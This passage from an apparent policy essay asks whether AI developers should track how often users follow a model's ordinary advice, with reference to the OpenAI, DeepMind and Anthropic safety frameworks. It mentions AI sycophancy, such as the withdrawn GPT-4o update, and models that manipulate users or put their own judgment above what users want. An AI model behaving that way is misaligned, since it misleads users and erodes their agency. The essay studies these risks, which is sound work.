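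The harm from ordinary advice falls well below that threshold. If each of the 20,000 extra resignations a month in the earlier example cost the person £5,000, the total would be £1.2 billion a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI means by severe harm. OpenAI may be right to concentrate its framework on catastrophes, but some other process has to cover harm that is small for each person and large in total.

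OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still assessed the model under the framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

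OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Published on 28 May, the framework explains how the company's practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). It covers manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference among its examples.

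OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks, which are cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It also has estimates of how likely and how severe the harm from the other three risks would be, but is still in the early stages of working out how to estimate this for manipulation.

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's concern about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. In March 2026, Google DeepMind still described the threshold as exploratory.

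Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, keeps a section on harmful manipulation. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes new lower tiers in the framework that give earlier warning of risks from weapons and misalignment.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. A four-point rise in how often users follow career advice is far from the kind of harm that this policy, like OpenAI's framework, is meant to prevent.

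A model could stay well below a manipulation threshold and still influence millions of decisions, because the threshold concerns whether someone could use the model to change many people's behaviour in a dangerous way. To check this, testers may tell the model to manipulate people. A test of ordinary advice would show whether a new version changes how often people follow good and bad suggestions when nobody has told the model to persuade them.

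### Objections to tracking

A published score might help manipulators choose a model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case. But it also reports which of six models changed opinions the most, so manipulators already have some guidance. A score for ordinary advice might even mislead them, since a model that people trust for sleep advice may not be the best at arguing for a tax cut.

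The data behind a score would be more dangerous than the score itself, because someone with thousands of conversations and a record of who acted afterwards could train a reward model to pick the replies most likely to make people act. In the study of 19 models, researchers trained a reward model to pick the replies most likely to change people's opinions. A developer could publish its results without releasing the conversations, but outsiders would then be less able to check them.

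The developer might also start trying to raise the score. OpenAI's thumbs ratings were useful for finding bad replies, but they caused problems once OpenAI used them as a reward. Keeping uptake out of the reward signals wouldn't fully solve this, because a developer that tests 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the highest uptake is still selecting for influence.

A target based on selectivity is safer, but a developer could score better on it by choosing test cases in which the bad advice is easy to spot. An outside evaluator could choose the cases instead.

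Another worry is that a developer that tracks what users do will begin to decide what they should do. Human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising models that seek immediate approval. According to the same passage, a model that privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment".

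High uptake could come from either fault. Graders can reduce the problem by judging advice against the user's own aims. If the employee cares more about leaving than about money, advice to resign after one more month of saving may be good for her, even if an expert would have stayed. This makes grading harder, and some users' aims will be unclear or conflict.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to AI persuasion may be getting people to engage, rather than finding the right technique. If so, the number of people who talk to a model may matter more than how much each conversation influences them. This is very plausible for a political campaign, but the developer of a chat assistant has already overcome that obstacle, because people who want advice start the conversation themselves.

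The number of decisions an update changes is its effect on uptake multiplied by the number of advice conversations. An update that raises uptake by four percentage points in a million conversations changes 40,000 decisions, while one that raises it by one point in ten million changes 100,000. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As an assistant gains users, a change in uptake that was once too small to matter may become worth testing for. Developers should therefore also track the number of advice conversations, which they can estimate from their logs with far less work than a trial requires.

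Exposure also includes repeated use. The effect of one persuasive conversation mostly fades within months, but weekly conversations may keep renewing it. A trial of a single conversation could therefore overstate the lasting effect on someone who asks once and understate it on a regular user.

The practical objection is that human trials are slow, and developers release models often. OpenAI faces the same difficulty in testing for dangerous capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and uses slower investigations, some involving people, to check the results. A developer could track influence the same way, using automated tests for routine releases and full human trials for major ones.

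### How much to measure and whom to tell

A developer has five broad options:

| Option | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| No tracking | Evidence that versions hardly differ in uptake, or that existing scores predict it |
| Counting features only | Evidence that features such as hedges and claims predict what users of current models do |
| Internal tracking | Differences large enough to matter, and limits set in advance |
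| Disclosure to outside evaluators | Reason to doubt that a company will judge its own results fairly, and a way to protect users' data |
| Public reporting | A standard test, and evidence that the scores would help users more than manipulators |

Developers don't yet have the evidence to justify not tracking influence. Several studies found differences of a few points when a model's instructions or settings changed, and the GPT-4o update showed that popular models can be poor advisers. But nobody has shown that successive versions differ much in how often people follow ordinary advice, so the case for a full trial before every release is also incomplete.

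Counting features takes so little effort that developers can justify using it as a warning. It shouldn't replace tests with people, since the fact-heavy prompt produced the fewest signatures in the second petition experiment.

Internal tracking would fit into companies' existing processes. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. A sharp change in a model's style could similarly trigger a small human trial. People whose success depends on user growth should not run the trial, since a more influential model may also be more popular.

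The main argument for outside evaluators is that a company has an interest in a favourable result. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Outside evaluators already test models for dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on independent external safety tests and another on such tests for weapons risks. Evaluators could also test influence by choosing the advice questions, grading a sample of the answers and repeating part of the trial. They would need access to both versions of the model, but not to ordinary users' private conversations.

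Public reporting would be the most useful option for people choosing an assistant, but it is the hardest to do well. If one company asks users about relationship advice after two weeks and another asks about investment advice straight away, their scores aren't comparable. People could also easily misread a single uptake score, since companies might advertise a high one and critics might treat it as proof of manipulation. Until there is a standard test, a company could report the change from its own previous model, with separate figures for good and bad advice. OpenAI has promised to describe the known limitations of smaller updates, and it could include these figures in those descriptions.

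A developer could find out which option it needs by testing models it has already released. It could compare four past versions with about 1,700 people each, at a cost of roughly $27,000 for the conversations plus recruitment, grading and follow-up. If two versions had similar accuracy and preference scores but differed by six points in uptake, that would show that those scores don't capture every important difference. If uptake for all four were within the margin of error of about three points, the developer could reasonably put off further full trials until it made a major change to its post-training or gained many more users.
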